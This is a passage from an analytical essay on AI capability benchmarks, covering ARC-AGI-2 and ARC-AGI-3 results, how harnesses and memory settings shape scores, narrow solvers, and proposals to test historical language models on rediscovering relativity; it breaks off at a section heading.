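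The hidden puzzles make it unlikely that o3 had memorised the answers. But it had been trained on puzzles in the same format, and it needed an enormous amount of computation to get the higher score. Chollet's formula doesn't count that computation, because its terms for priors and experience measure information. He mentioned efficiency in computation, time and energy only as measures that researchers could add. Nobody can calculate the formula, so cost has become the usual measure. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* plots each score against cost per puzzle and calls the relationship a key measure of efficiency. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of ARC research, finds that systems with similar accuracy differ in efficiency by a factor of more than 1,000. These figures omit the cost of training the models, even though training is when developers do most of the "buying" that Chollet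 warned about.

### Results on ARC-AGI-2

ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the organisers' technical report, between two and ten people tried each puzzle, and the results showed that people with no prior training can solve all of them. This doesn't mean that any one person could solve the whole set.

That year's contest drew 1,455 teams, none of which won the grand prize. Ivan Sorokin and Jean-Francois Puget of NVIDIA took first place with a score of 24.03%, at 20 cents per puzzle. NVIDIA says their team, NVARC, fine-tuned a language model with only 4 billion weights. The second and third place entries scored 16.5% and 12.6%.

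Larger models with extra software overtook these entries within months. In December 2025, the company Poetiq scored 75% on the public evaluation puzzles by having GPT-5.2 write a program for each puzzle, run it and fix the errors (The Decoder, *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization*). *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) reports 72.9% on the hidden, semi-private puzzles at $38.99 each, the highest verified score when ARC Prize announced it in February. That is three times NVARC's score at about 195 times the cost. Land's solver scored only slightly higher on the public puzzles, at 76.1%, so memorised public answers can't explain much of its success.

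By the middle of 2026, leading models could solve most of ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 89.2% in June and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 95.8% in November. Both models and eight other entries scored 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1. The identical scores suggest the best models now fail the same one or two puzzles.

These models run on their makers' computers, whereas the contest required the same ability offline and on a small budget. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* set a target of 85% on the private puzzles, and 2026 was the last year for ARC-AGI-2. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports that four teams passed the target and that Yi-Chia Chen, who competed as Fields Model, came first with 91.25%. EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) gives the same score and says that Chen won the first ARC-AGI grand prize. On 120 puzzles, 91.25%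 is 109.5 points, with a standard error of about 2.6 percentage points. Chen's score was therefore about 2.4 standard errors above the target, and it was nearly four times the previous year's winning score.

*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another strong entry, which scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard. It uses an open language model with 176 billion weights, heavily compressed to fit the contest's hardware. Several copies of the model work on a puzzle separately, writing programs and testing them on the examples. Another process then inspects the solutions and revises the answers. Frieder attributes the score to many complementary choices in design and training.

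### How well narrow solvers do

Several systems that can do little except ARC puzzles have scored higher than we would expect if a high score showed general intelligence. The scores below come from different sets of puzzles, so small differences between them mean little.

| Solver | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Vakde's small network, trained from scratch | 44% | 7% |
| Tiny recursive network | 50.0% | 8.3% |
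| AlexNot, with no neural network | not reported | 13.33% |
| 76-million-weight model, trained from scratch | not reported | 35.69% |
| GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% |

Vakde trained a network using only ARC puzzles, which took an hour and a half on one consumer graphics card and cost 67 cents. The recursive network in *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) was also trained directly on the puzzles, along with altered copies of them and a related set of puzzles. Neither system was trained on text, so neither could answer a question about history.

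*Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, by Case and Danger, describes AlexNot, a purely symbolic system that searches for short programs that turn a puzzle's example inputs into their outputs. Hand-written pattern-matchers for core knowledge guide the search. AlexNot costs about $0.000035 per puzzle, and anyone can read its reasoning. Combined with NVARC's 2025 entry, it reached 31.53%. Case and Danger also made a version that rediscovers known differential equations from data, so the method has uses outside ARC. However, they adapted it themselves, so by Chollet's developer-aware standard this is evidence of their generality more than of AlexNot's.

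Faisal reports that the 76-million-weight model scored 35.69% on the ARC-AGI-2 public leaderboard, well above the previous year's winning score, though it is about a fiftieth of the size of NVARC's model. A small specialist model could thus reach a score that someone might have taken as a sign of progress towards general intelligence a year earlier, in late 2025.

These solvers show that a narrow system can exploit a lot in the puzzles, and that a middling score is almost no evidence of generality. None of them came close to 85%, so they don't prove that a narrow system can pass. A high score is better evidence, but many high-scoring entries also used methods designed for ARC. When an observer objected that Poetiq's approach might not transfer to real work, the company replied that its ARC solver was specialised but that the system behind it was meant for general use. If so, the evidence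 for generality would have to come from that system's performance on other tasks.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues more broadly that defining general intelligence through ARC ties it to one class of abstraction puzzle, so the benchmark may measure aptitude for those puzzles rather than general intelligence. ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3, a set of games with no stated rules or goal, both test whether a model can learn new rules, but in July 2026 GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 and only 7.78% on ARC-AGI-3. This gap supports the objection, although scores on the games also depend on the software that connects a model to them, and later models did far better.

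### Right answers from unintended rules

A solver can also produce the right grid for the wrong reason. In the worked puzzle above, a program might get the right answer by keeping the colour with the most squares, without recognising shapes. But if the test grid contained a second red pair, there would be four red squares and three green ones, and the program would keep red even though the largest shape would still be green.

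Melanie Mitchell's research group looked for this kind of shortcut with ConceptARC, a set of simpler puzzles grouped by concept, such as "inside" or "above". They asked models for the rule behind each answer as well as the grid. Some models matched people's accuracy when the grids were in text form, but their stated rules relied on surface features, such as the numbers that stood for colours, more often than people's did. With images, models sometimes stated the intended rule but failed to apply it. A score based only on the grids therefore overstates a model's grasp of the concepts with text and may understate it with images. The stated rules are also imperfect evidence, because they may not match the method the model used.

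*PotARCin* (2026) tests whether a model can apply the rule it has inferred from an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle in several closely related ways. The test doesn't depend on the model's account of its method. It would catch the colour-counting program if one of the related grids contained a second red pair.

A solver's ability to reuse its rule matters more for Chollet's definition than for the contest. In his terms, the skill is a program that handles any further input for the same puzzle, and one correct grid is only a sample of its output. With one test grid and two attempts, there are few chances to detect that a solver has the wrong rule.

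### A remaining gap, not a certificate

In 2019 Chollet suggested that a human-level ARC solver would let people use a handful of examples to program an AI for a wide range of tasks that normally need human intelligence. He noted in support that people's scores on similar puzzles predict how well they do on other cognitive tasks. But a correlation found in people need not hold for machines that acquire the skill in a different way, as his own argument about chess shows. He called the claims "highly speculative" and said that programs might pass the test through unintelligent shortcuts. He also listed among ARC's flaws that nobody had shown its scores to predict anything else.

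Chollet wrote that ARC aims at broad generalisation, so he did not design it to certify general intelligence. He distinguishes three degrees of generalisation. Local generalisation is handling new examples of a known task. Broad generalisation is handling a wide category of related tasks, including ones the developers did not foresee. Extreme generalisation, which he calls general intelligence, is handling entirely new tasks across many domains.

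When o3 passed 85%, Chollet said that ARC-AGI was a research tool, not a decisive test for artificial general intelligence, and that o3 still failed some very easy puzzles. On this view, each version of the benchmark measures a remaining gap between people and AI. The organisers likewise describe ARC-AGI-3 as aimed at "the next open gap", according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*.

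This is a reasonable defence, and it implies that failing the test is more informative than passing it. Suppose a general system would have a 95% chance of reaching a score of 85%, and a narrow system built for the contest would have a 50% chance. If the initial probability that a system is general is 10%, a pass raises it to only about 17%, while a failure lowers it to about 1%. The years in which language models scored close to zero were therefore fairly strong evidence that they lacked something people have, unless they failed because of how researchers presented the grids.

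No version of ARC can settle whether an AI system has general intelligence, since the designers can replace each version that AI systems pass. Chollet says artificial general intelligence will have arrived when people can no longer devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. That criterion covers far more than grid puzzles, but it depends on how widely people search for such tasks.

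## ARC-AGI-3, games with no stated rules or goal

The ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. Each task is a small video game with no instructions or stated goal. Players have to gather evidence by trying actions and watching what happens, whereas ARC-AGI-2 puzzles provide all the evidence in their examples.

The foundation also changed the format because it believed that AI companies' models had in effect practised the old one. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), its technical report, describes a test on ARC-AGI-2 in which Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think wrote in its reasoning that green was 3 and magenta was 6. ARC uses those codes, but the prompt hadn't mentioned ARC or what the numbers stood for. The organisers suspect that models had trained on very large numbers of similar puzzles, perhaps ones that a model had written and checked itself.

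### What the player sees and has to find out

At each turn, the player receives a grid of 64 by 64 cells, each in one of 16 colours, and a list of the actions the game allows. A game can allow up to seven actions: five keys, an undo, and selecting a cell. A person sees the colours on a screen, while a language model gets them as codes in text. The game doesn't advance until the player moves, so quick reactions don't help. The prompt tells the model only that it is playing a game, that its goal is to win, and how to reply.

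ARC Prize divides the player's work into exploration, modelling, goal-setting and planning. One of the public games, ls20, requires all four. *Schema* (Zeng, Wang et al., 2026) describes several of its levels. A player who explores by pressing keys finds that they are carrying a symbol around the grid. They must then model the rules. Touching one kind of marker rotates the symbol, and touching another changes its colour. The player has limited energy, and each refuelling station works only once.

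The player has to infer from the screen that the goal is to make the symbol match a target and then take it there. Planning matters more on later levels. On level 5 the rotation marker moves, so the player must time contact with it and still have enough energy to finish. On level 2, one AI agent ran out of energy because it wrongly assumed that it could reuse the refuelling stations. It kept going for 42 actions after the first sign that its predictions were wrong, then returned to an empty station.

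The foundation's designers made 135 games by hand. Of these, 25 are public, 55 are semi-private (for testing commercial models over the internet) and 55 are fully private (for the offline contest). The designers avoided resemblances to existing video games and also tested their own games for similarity. They treated two games as too similar if one program could solve both and was less than about half as long as two separate solutions. Random play should solve a level at most once in 10,000 attempts, though the designers accept some lucky wins on the easy first level. Random play wins the first level of ls20 one time in 355. The hidden games are harder than the public ones and deliberately different from them.

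### Counting actions

ARC Prize compares the number of actions a system takes with the number taken by people who were also seeing the game for the first time. It calls this measure Relative Human Action Efficiency. Only moves in the game count as actions. Thinking, writing notes and running code are free. The score for a level is

level score = min(1.15, (h ÷ a)²)

where h is the human baseline for that level and a is the number of actions the system took. A level that the system doesn't finish scores 0. Because of the square, a system that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets only 25%.

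The score for a game is an average of its level scores, weighted by level number (1 for level 1, 2 for level 2, and so on) because the first levels are easy. The game score can't exceed the weighted share of levels finished, so playing some levels very efficiently can't make up for leaving others unfinished. The total score is the average of all the game scores.

Here is an invented example with six levels:

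| Level (weight) | Human baseline | System's actions | Level score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 8 | 115% (capped) | 1.15 |
| 2 | 20 | 20 | 100% | 2.00 |
| 3 | 30 | 40 | 56.25% | 1.69 |
| 4 | 40 | 80 | 25% | 1.00 |
| 5 | 50 | 200 | 6.25% | 0.31 |
| 6 | 60 | not finished | 0% | 0 |

The last column adds up to 6.15 and the weights to 21, so the game score is 29.3%. That is below the limit for finishing five levels, which is 15 ÷ 21, or 71.4%. (The formula printed in the *ARC-AGI-3* report applies the cap before squaring, which would allow a level score of 132%. But the report's text caps the level score at 115%, so I have used that.)

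A low score can therefore mean that a system is slow rather than stuck. ARC Prize stops a system when it has used five times the baseline number of actions on a level. A system that finished every level of every game just within that limit would score 4%. But the low scores of early 2026 came mostly from unfinished games.

### The human baseline

ARC Prize recruited members of the public for 90-minute sessions at a test centre in San Francisco. It paid them $115 to $140 to take part, plus $5 for each game they finished. They had one attempt at each game, with a limit of 30 minutes. According to the technical report, 486 participants tried 414 candidate games. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives the number of participants as 458. About ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of them finished it.

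The baseline for a level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. When four or five people completed it, ARC Prize uses the third-best result. It originally used the second-best result, but a single lucky run could set the standard too high.

At least two people finished each game, and in that sense ARC Prize is right that people can solve 100% of them. But in the data for the public games, people finished the whole game in only 145 of 342 attempts (42%). All ten people who tried the easiest game finished it, but only two of 14 finished one of the hardest. People who get stuck on a level don't affect its baseline, so an AI system that scores 100% has matched the typical *successful* player on every level. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game logs that the average tester would score 48% on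 the public games.

### From under 1% to 100% in eight months

The best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. The table shows how the official scores then rose. In September, ARC Prize began testing leading models with two harnesses, so the table has a column for each. A harness is the software that feeds a model observations, stores its notes or reasoning, and carries out its actions.

| 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
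|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | not tested |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | not tested |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | not tested |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The September scores are from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the score for Opus 5 is from ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). The standard-harness scores for the last three models come from a news report by Faisal. ARC Prize's results page lists one score per model without naming the harness. Those scores match the right-hand column, so Fable 5.2 presumably also used an adapter to score 97.7%.

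According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the same harness where GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. That is a very large improvement in two months. When OpenAI launched Astra, many people compared Sol's score with Astra's 99.9%, which came from a different harness. Even scores from the standard harness are not perfectly comparable across the year, because the organisers reworded the prompt to explicitly invite models to carry notes forward, as ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* reports.

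### What the model remembers between moves

According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, the standard harness carries forward whatever notes the model writes. The other harness, the provider adapter, uses features of the model company's own service to preserve the model's private reasoning between moves. When the conversation gets too long, the adapter also replaces the older part with a summary, which is called compaction.

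OpenAI investigated the difference in July, after GPT-5.6 Sol's poor result. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn from a record of its moves and some brief notes. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. A grid has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell, that is enough for about 42 grids, and some levels take people or models more moves than that.

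OpenAI then turned on two settings it already used in its products, retained reasoning and compaction. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text. It solved all six levels of one game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. OpenAI had an obvious interest in a higher score, and it gives no separate results for each setting. But ARC Prize later found a similar gap when it tested Astra on hidden games.

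ARC Prize's results for Astra also suggest why the gap is so large. In the standard harness, the score rose from 38.6% at medium reasoning effort to 62.7% at maximum. With the adapter, it was between 98.4% and 99.9% at every effort level from medium up. A model that remembers its earlier conclusions doesn't need to think as hard on every move as one that has forgotten them. With reasoning turned off, Astra still scored 96.7% with the adapter, according to TNW. That run should have had little or no private reasoning to preserve, so most of the benefit probably came from keeping a better record of the game.

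The better result was also cheaper, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

### Harnesses that supply a method

Schema, the system that Zeng and colleagues built, has the model write the rules of a game as a computer program, and checks the program against every move made so far. The model can then search for a plan inside the program without using up any actions. When Schema carries out the plan, it stops at the first result the program failed to predict, so that the model can correct the rules.

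On the 25 public games, Claude Fable 5 scored 58.7% in Claude Code, Anthropic's ordinary coding software, and 99.2% in Schema. In Schema, it finished all 183 levels with 57% as many actions as the human baseline. Several parts of Schema's method contributed to the gain. Claude Opus 4.8, an older model, scored 72.9% on the ten hardest games with the full system, 58.8% when it had to write its rules in prose, and 52.4% when Schema no longer stopped at failed predictions.

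These results are for the public games only, and ARC Prize has not verified them. The organisers refuse to treat any score on the public games as a measure of progress, because a harness's designers can study those games. To illustrate the problem, they released a harness that scores 100% on all of them by replaying human moves. Zeng, Wang and colleagues also used a generous procedure in an earlier announcement, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. They ran one model first, used another model to rerun any game with a score below 80, and kept the higher score.

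The organisers have good reason to be cautious. Before the launch, they hired researchers to build harnesses around three of the public games, then tested the harnesses on the others. A harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game, but the model scored 0% on another game with or without it. There is better evidence that Schema works across different games, because it also helped on DiG-bench, a separate set of text games. GPT-6 Astra at medium effort won 19 of the 21 public DiG-bench games with Schema and 11 without it.

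TNW reports that a harness built by NVIDIA took Claude Opus 5 from a score of 30.2% to clearing every level, but doesn't say whether the games were public or semi-private. Clearing every level is a weaker result than scoring 100%, because a system can do it with far more actions than people need.

The annual contest tests such systems more cleanly because entries play hidden games. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won with 72.56%, and that nobody claimed the $700,000 grand prize. Frieder's entry, which scored 75.56% on the contest's public leaderboard, ran an open model on a single graphics processor. It kept files of confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts. Frieder did not train the model's weights on the test games, so everything the model learned about a game was in the conversation or in those files.

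### Does the ability belong to the model?

In March the organisers held that official scores should use no special harness, because a generally intelligent system wouldn't need outside help with each new task. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet took a different position after OpenAI's experiment, objecting to harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but accepting general settings that any customer can use. He acknowledged that comparing companies with different settings could be unfair, but thought this acceptable if they reported the settings and the cost.

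I think this is the right distinction. A provider adapter stores and summarises text in the same way whatever the task. It contains nothing about the games, so it can't be the source of a model's ability to work them out. The people in San Francisco could also remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier. The 99.9% score is the better measure of whether GPT-6.2 Astra can learn an unfamiliar game, and the 62.7% score measures how well it does when it has to rely on its own notes. Relying on notes is also a skill, and models differ in it. Fable 5.2 beats Astra in the standard harness but is slightly behind it with an adapter.

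Schema is a harder case because the model still has to discover every rule, but people supplied the strategy of writing rules as code, testing them against the full record and searching for a plan. By Chollet's standard, which counts the developers' knowledge as part of the system, some of the credit for Schema's score belongs to its developers. The replay harness is the extreme case, since people supplied all of the ability it shows.

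No model can play without some software around it, so an evaluator always measures the model and software together. Their general intelligence depends on whether they also work, unchanged, on other unfamiliar tasks.

### What the low early scores had shown

When leading models scored under 1%, ARC Prize concluded that they were poor at exploring, revising hypotheses and planning. Its *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 records of games and the models' reasoning to find out why, and identified three common problems. The models noticed what an action did without working out what it was for. They mistook the games for familiar ones, as when GPT-5.5 treated the game ls20 as Breakout. They also sometimes won a level without understanding it. In ka59, Opus 4.7 finished level 1 in 37 actions with a wrong theory of what clicking did, then made no progress on level 2.

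Some of these failures seem to come from forgetting. In one game, GPT-5.5's reasoning included the right idea but kept returning to Tetris, Frogger and Pong, which is not surprising if the harness discarded that reasoning after every move. But in ka59, Opus 4.7's reasoning stuck to a wrong idea, and better memory alone would not have fixed that.

Opus 4.8's official score was 1.5%, but on the public games it scored 45.4% in Claude Code and 86.1% in Schema. The public games are easier, though probably not by nearly enough to explain the difference, since in the official harness Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the hidden ones. The official score was therefore very weak evidence about what Opus 4.8 could do with ordinary coding tools. Part of the gap between GPT-5.6's scores on ARC-AGI-2 and on the games also came from the harness.

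However, not every harness with a memory would have revealed the ability. The *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* includes ARC Prize's test of OpenClaw, a harness with memory and tools for running code, which scored only 5.2% on the public games in May. Other people's systems on the list scored 20.5% and 63.1%.

The early scores accurately measured only how those models performed when a customer connected them in the simplest way. They also correctly showed that the models had a lot of room to improve. In the standard harness, the best score rose from 0.5% in March to 81.2% by December, an increase that better memory settings can't explain.

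### What GPT-6 Astra did

ARC Prize reports that Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact symbolic models, writing the mechanics as logical rules and inventing its own shorthand to track the state of a game and plan moves. Claude Opus 5 had shown signs of this in July, when it translated games into algebra and wrote equations for reflections. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes this as new behaviour.

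Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. This must refer to runs with the adapter, because a model that did so well would have scored higher than 62.7%. The comparison somewhat favors Astra, because its thinking doesn't count as an action, while the people were working against the clock and earned their bonus for finishing a game, however many moves they used. Astra's run with the adapter also cost about $340 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers, who each tried about nine games in a session, less than $20 per game.

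Efficient play also doesn't show that Astra learned the way people do. *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) warns that similar efficiency, or even a similar sequence of moves, doesn't show that a person and a model acquired the same abstractions. But this matters more for psychology than for generality, because a system that learns new games differently from people has still learned them.

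Astra's training probably didn't include the rules of the particular games. ARC Prize keeps the semi-private games off the web, although testing commercial models on them carries a small risk of a leak. Copying from the public games wouldn't be enough, because the hidden games use mostly different mechanics.

Astra could still have been trained in the more general skill of working out unfamiliar grid games. By September, the format had been public for more than a year, and ARC Prize had released 25 games and hundreds of recorded human playthroughs. A developer could have trained a model on thousands of similar games, much as the organisers suspect happened with the earlier puzzles, and ARC Prize's tests can't rule this out. The mathematics and computer code used to train models also contain many examples of writing rules in logic and inventing notation. Astra might best be described as having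 applied familiar tools to rules that were new to it, without anyone telling it which tools to use.

This is stronger evidence of generality than a high score on the puzzles, because the player has to find the goal as well as the rule and keep learning over many levels. Simple methods have also done much worse. In 2025 Tufa Labs won a preview contest with a small network that learned which actions would change the picture, and then searched. It scored 12.58% on three hidden games, which is impressive for such a simple method but far from 99.9%. A narrow system could plausibly match Astra if it had been trained on a huge variety of grid games, but it might be poor at everything else.

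OpenAI presented the result as the start of the era of artificial general intelligence. ARC Prize replied that it was "not claiming that it is AGI", and Knoop said there was not enough evidence to call it that. This fits what the organisers had said about earlier versions, that each measures a gap between people and AI. The report had defined beating ARC-AGI-3 as matching human efficiency on new games, not as reaching general intelligence.

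### ARC-AGI-4 and the "invention gap"

The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. Faisal says it will target what the organisers call the invention gap, with tasks that require new ideas as well as known ones. Case and Danger describe its subject as open-ended innovation.

A test of invention will be harder to score, because its designers can't write an answer key for ideas that nobody has had yet. An ARC-AGI-1 puzzle has one correct grid, and an ARC-AGI-3 game has a winning state that its designer wrote into the code. The designers of an invention test could set a goal that known methods don't reach and check whether a system reaches it, but they would have to show that no known method would have worked.

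The human baseline may also be difficult to keep. ARC Prize has so far included only tasks that at least two ordinary people solved, and for the games those people had half an hour at most. Most people don't have a genuinely new idea in half an hour. If the organisers keep the two-person rule, the tasks can require only small inventions, but if they relax it, the test will no longer measure something that people find easy and AI systems find hard.

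## The Einstein test, rediscovering science from older knowledge

In the Einstein test, developers train a system only on what people knew before a great scientific discovery, and examiners see whether it makes the discovery again. This makes invention easier to score because the discovery is already known.

### Relativity from the knowledge of 1911 or 1901

At an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis proposed training a language model on human knowledge up to 1911 to see whether it would find general relativity, the theory of gravity that Albert Einstein completed in 1915. Hassabis sees this as a test of artificial general intelligence (AGI), according to 张's *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (2026), a report in China's Science and Technology Daily that draws on an article in Nature. 虎嗅网's *Google DeepMind CEO测试AI创造力* (2026) discusses another version, in which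 the cut-off is 1901 and the target is special relativity, Einstein's 1905 theory of space and time.

The 1901 and 1911 cut-offs set different tasks. *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) recounts that in 1907 Einstein had what he called the happiest thought of his life, that a person falling from a roof feels no gravity. He concluded that nobody can tell gravity from acceleration within a small region. Physicists call this the equivalence principle, and Einstein included an early form of it in a review article he was writing. A model trained on the physics journals of 1911 would therefore start with the central idea of general relativity, and its main task would be to find the mathematics. A model with the 1901 cut-off would have to find the central ideas of special relativity for itself.

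### A procedure with an undisclosed target

David Benrimoh, David Harel, Nace Mikus, Peter Stone and Ariel Rosenfeld worked out a fuller procedure, first in a preprint of January 2025 and then in an article of May 2026. It has five steps:

1. The developers submit the system's architecture, specification and training procedure to the examiners.
2. A committee of experts chooses a historical breakthrough without disclosing it to the developers, and collects the knowledge available before it. The system trains on this collection and nothing else, and may consult it again during the test.
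3. The examiners tell the system which unsolved problems faced scientists of the period, taking care not to point towards the solution.
4. Experts act as research assistants. If the system asks for the result of an experiment that scientists of the time had done or could have done, the experts supply the data. Otherwise they tell it that the experiment was not feasible, and it can design another.
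5. The run ends when the system says it has succeeded, asserts a wrong answer or gives up. The experts formally compare its answer with the historical discovery, and it passes if the two are equivalent or its own is better.

Keeping the target secret improves on Hassabis's version, because developers who know that the answer is general relativity can choose a design that suits it, and by Chollet's standard their knowledge counts as part of the system. But secrecy is expensive, because if the committee picks three breakthroughs from different years, the developers have to train three models, each on text from before its own cut-off. The test would then assess a way of building AI rather than a particular model.

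An examiner applying the stopping rule in the fifth step would have failed Einstein in 1913, two years before he succeeded. That year he and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann published a draft of general relativity with the wrong equations. They had already found nearly the right ones but rejected them because they mistakenly thought these did not reduce to Newton's law where gravity is weak. Einstein believed that only details remained, and late in 1914 he was still trying to prove that the draft was the only possible theory.

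The formal comparison has a gap too. Special relativity includes a formula for the time of an event as measured by a moving observer:

t′ = (t − vx ÷ c²) ÷ √(1 − v² ÷ c²)

Here t and x are the time and position of the event for an observer at rest, v is the speed of the moving observer, and c is the speed of light. At 60% of the speed of light, a moving clock records eight hours while clocks at rest record ten. Physicists such as Henri Poincaré had used t′ before Einstein, but Zahavy says they regarded it as a fictitious time. Einstein's radical step was to say that it was simply time. A system could write this formula while still assuming that one true time holds for everyone, and it would get full marks if the experts only compared equations, so they would also have to ask it what t′ means.

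Benrimoh and colleagues deliberately left many details of the test, such as time limits and the number of breakthroughs a system must reproduce, to historians and other specialists.

### A model trained on text from before 1900

Researchers have begun to build historical language models, which are trained only on text from before a chosen date. Michael Hla, an independent researcher, built one called Machina Mirabilis, or GPT-1900, to see whether it could arrive at quantum mechanics and both theories of relativity. It has 3.29 billion weights, and *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, the description published with one version, lists 22 billion tokens of training text from before 1900. Hla then trained the model further on physics texts, and later used reinforcement learning, which rewards better answers, to train it on observations that nineteenth-century physics can't explain.

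Hla's prompts described phenomena such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. 张 reports that the model once answered that light breaks up into a great many separate pulses, which is close to Einstein's 1905 proposal that light comes in packets of energy. But the model usually failed, producing plausible sentences in the style of old physics books without connecting the phenomena. It also didn't develop its promising answer further.

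Even the promising answer may not have been new. Isaac Newton thought that light was a stream of particles, and nineteenth-century books often discussed his theory, if only to reject it. The model could have reached the idea of separate pulses by slightly adapting that theory. Einstein's proposal also tied the energy of each packet to the colour of the light, which explained measurements that Newton's theory did not.

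The reinforcement learning may also have helped the model. It trained the model to assume that its physics would fail on the cases it saw, which physicists in 1899 had no particular reason to believe. If the grader had the modern explanation, each reward also gave the model a little information about it. Hla's published version is the one saved when the evaluation score peaked, and selecting it that way uses the answers again.

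*GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)* notes that the standard model's training data included some text from after 1900, so Hla trained a cleaner version. He also trained *GPT-1905* on about 40 billion tokens of books and newspapers from before 1905, which would give the model access to Max Planck's early work on radiation and Hendrik Lorentz's theory of the electron.

### Talkie, a model from 1930

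Talkie is a much larger historical model. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe training its 13 billion weights on 260 billion tokens of mostly English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. They chose the cutoff because American copyright on the texts had expired. It is too late to test the rediscovery of relativity, which was famous by 1930, but they suggest later targets, such as Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers or the helicopter patent of 1935. They raise Hassabis's question about general relativity but do not report testing it.

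Levine and colleagues tested whether their historical models could learn to program from a few examples of Python, a language that appeared 60 years after the cut-off. The models solved a small share of the problems, and every correct program was either a single simple line or a slight change to one of the examples. In the best case, Talkie was given a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. They say this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. But a problem counted as solved if any of 100 attempts worked, and a model that makes small random edits could easily make that change by chance.

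Talkie also shows how hard it is to keep later knowledge out of a model. Archives give some modern documents the wrong date, and editors add introductions and footnotes to old books. Levine and colleagues wrote a filter that looks for anachronistic phrases, but an earlier version of the model could still name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list laws he had signed. The 13-billion-parameter version contains some details about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. According to 张, it could sometimes answer questions about the 1950s.

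As a rough check, Levine and colleagues measured how well the model predicted the wording of nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events. Its predictions got worse for events after 1930, most noticeably for the 1950s and 1960s. The larger drop may have come late because text about the 1930s and 1940s leaked in, or because those decades were more like the 1920s. This kind of check also wouldn't find a single misdated physics textbook, a leak that would ruin an Einstein test.

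Later knowledge can also enter when developers teach a model to converse. To avoid modern examples, Levine and colleagues began with old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias. But they then used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge Talkie's answers, and after this stage an earlier version wrote in the numbered lists typical of the modern web. A modern model's judgments might also steer Talkie toward modern physical theories.

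### Too little text

Even without leaks, a historical model may be too weak for a failure to mean much. Levine and colleagues trained a twin of Talkie on the modern web, using the same design and amount of computation. The twin did better on standard tests, and removing questions that would make no sense in 1930 closed only about half the gap. They attribute the rest partly to the subjects that old texts cover and partly to scanning errors. In their experiments, models learned only 30% as efficiently from ordinary machine transcriptions as from human ones. Simple automatic corrections raised this to 70%. Newer transcription systems make fewer errors but sometimes insert modern facts.

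The published loss formula that Arora and Goyal use gives a rough estimate of how much the shortage of text raises a model's loss. Its term for training data is 410.7 ÷ D^0.28, where D is the number of tokens. This comes to 0.52 for Hla's 22 billion tokens, 0.26 for Talkie's 260 billion, and 0.18 for a trillion. The term for Hla's network size is 0.24, so even an infinitely large network would remove less than a third of the avoidable loss. The formula describes models trained on modern text, so these figures are only approximate.

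Levine and colleagues estimate that they can collect well over a trillion tokens from before 1931, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022. Such a model would still be far weaker than today's, and a 1911 cut-off would leave less text. Einstein also published in German, and a model trained on English books and newspapers would miss much of the physics of his time.

### Hints and hindsight

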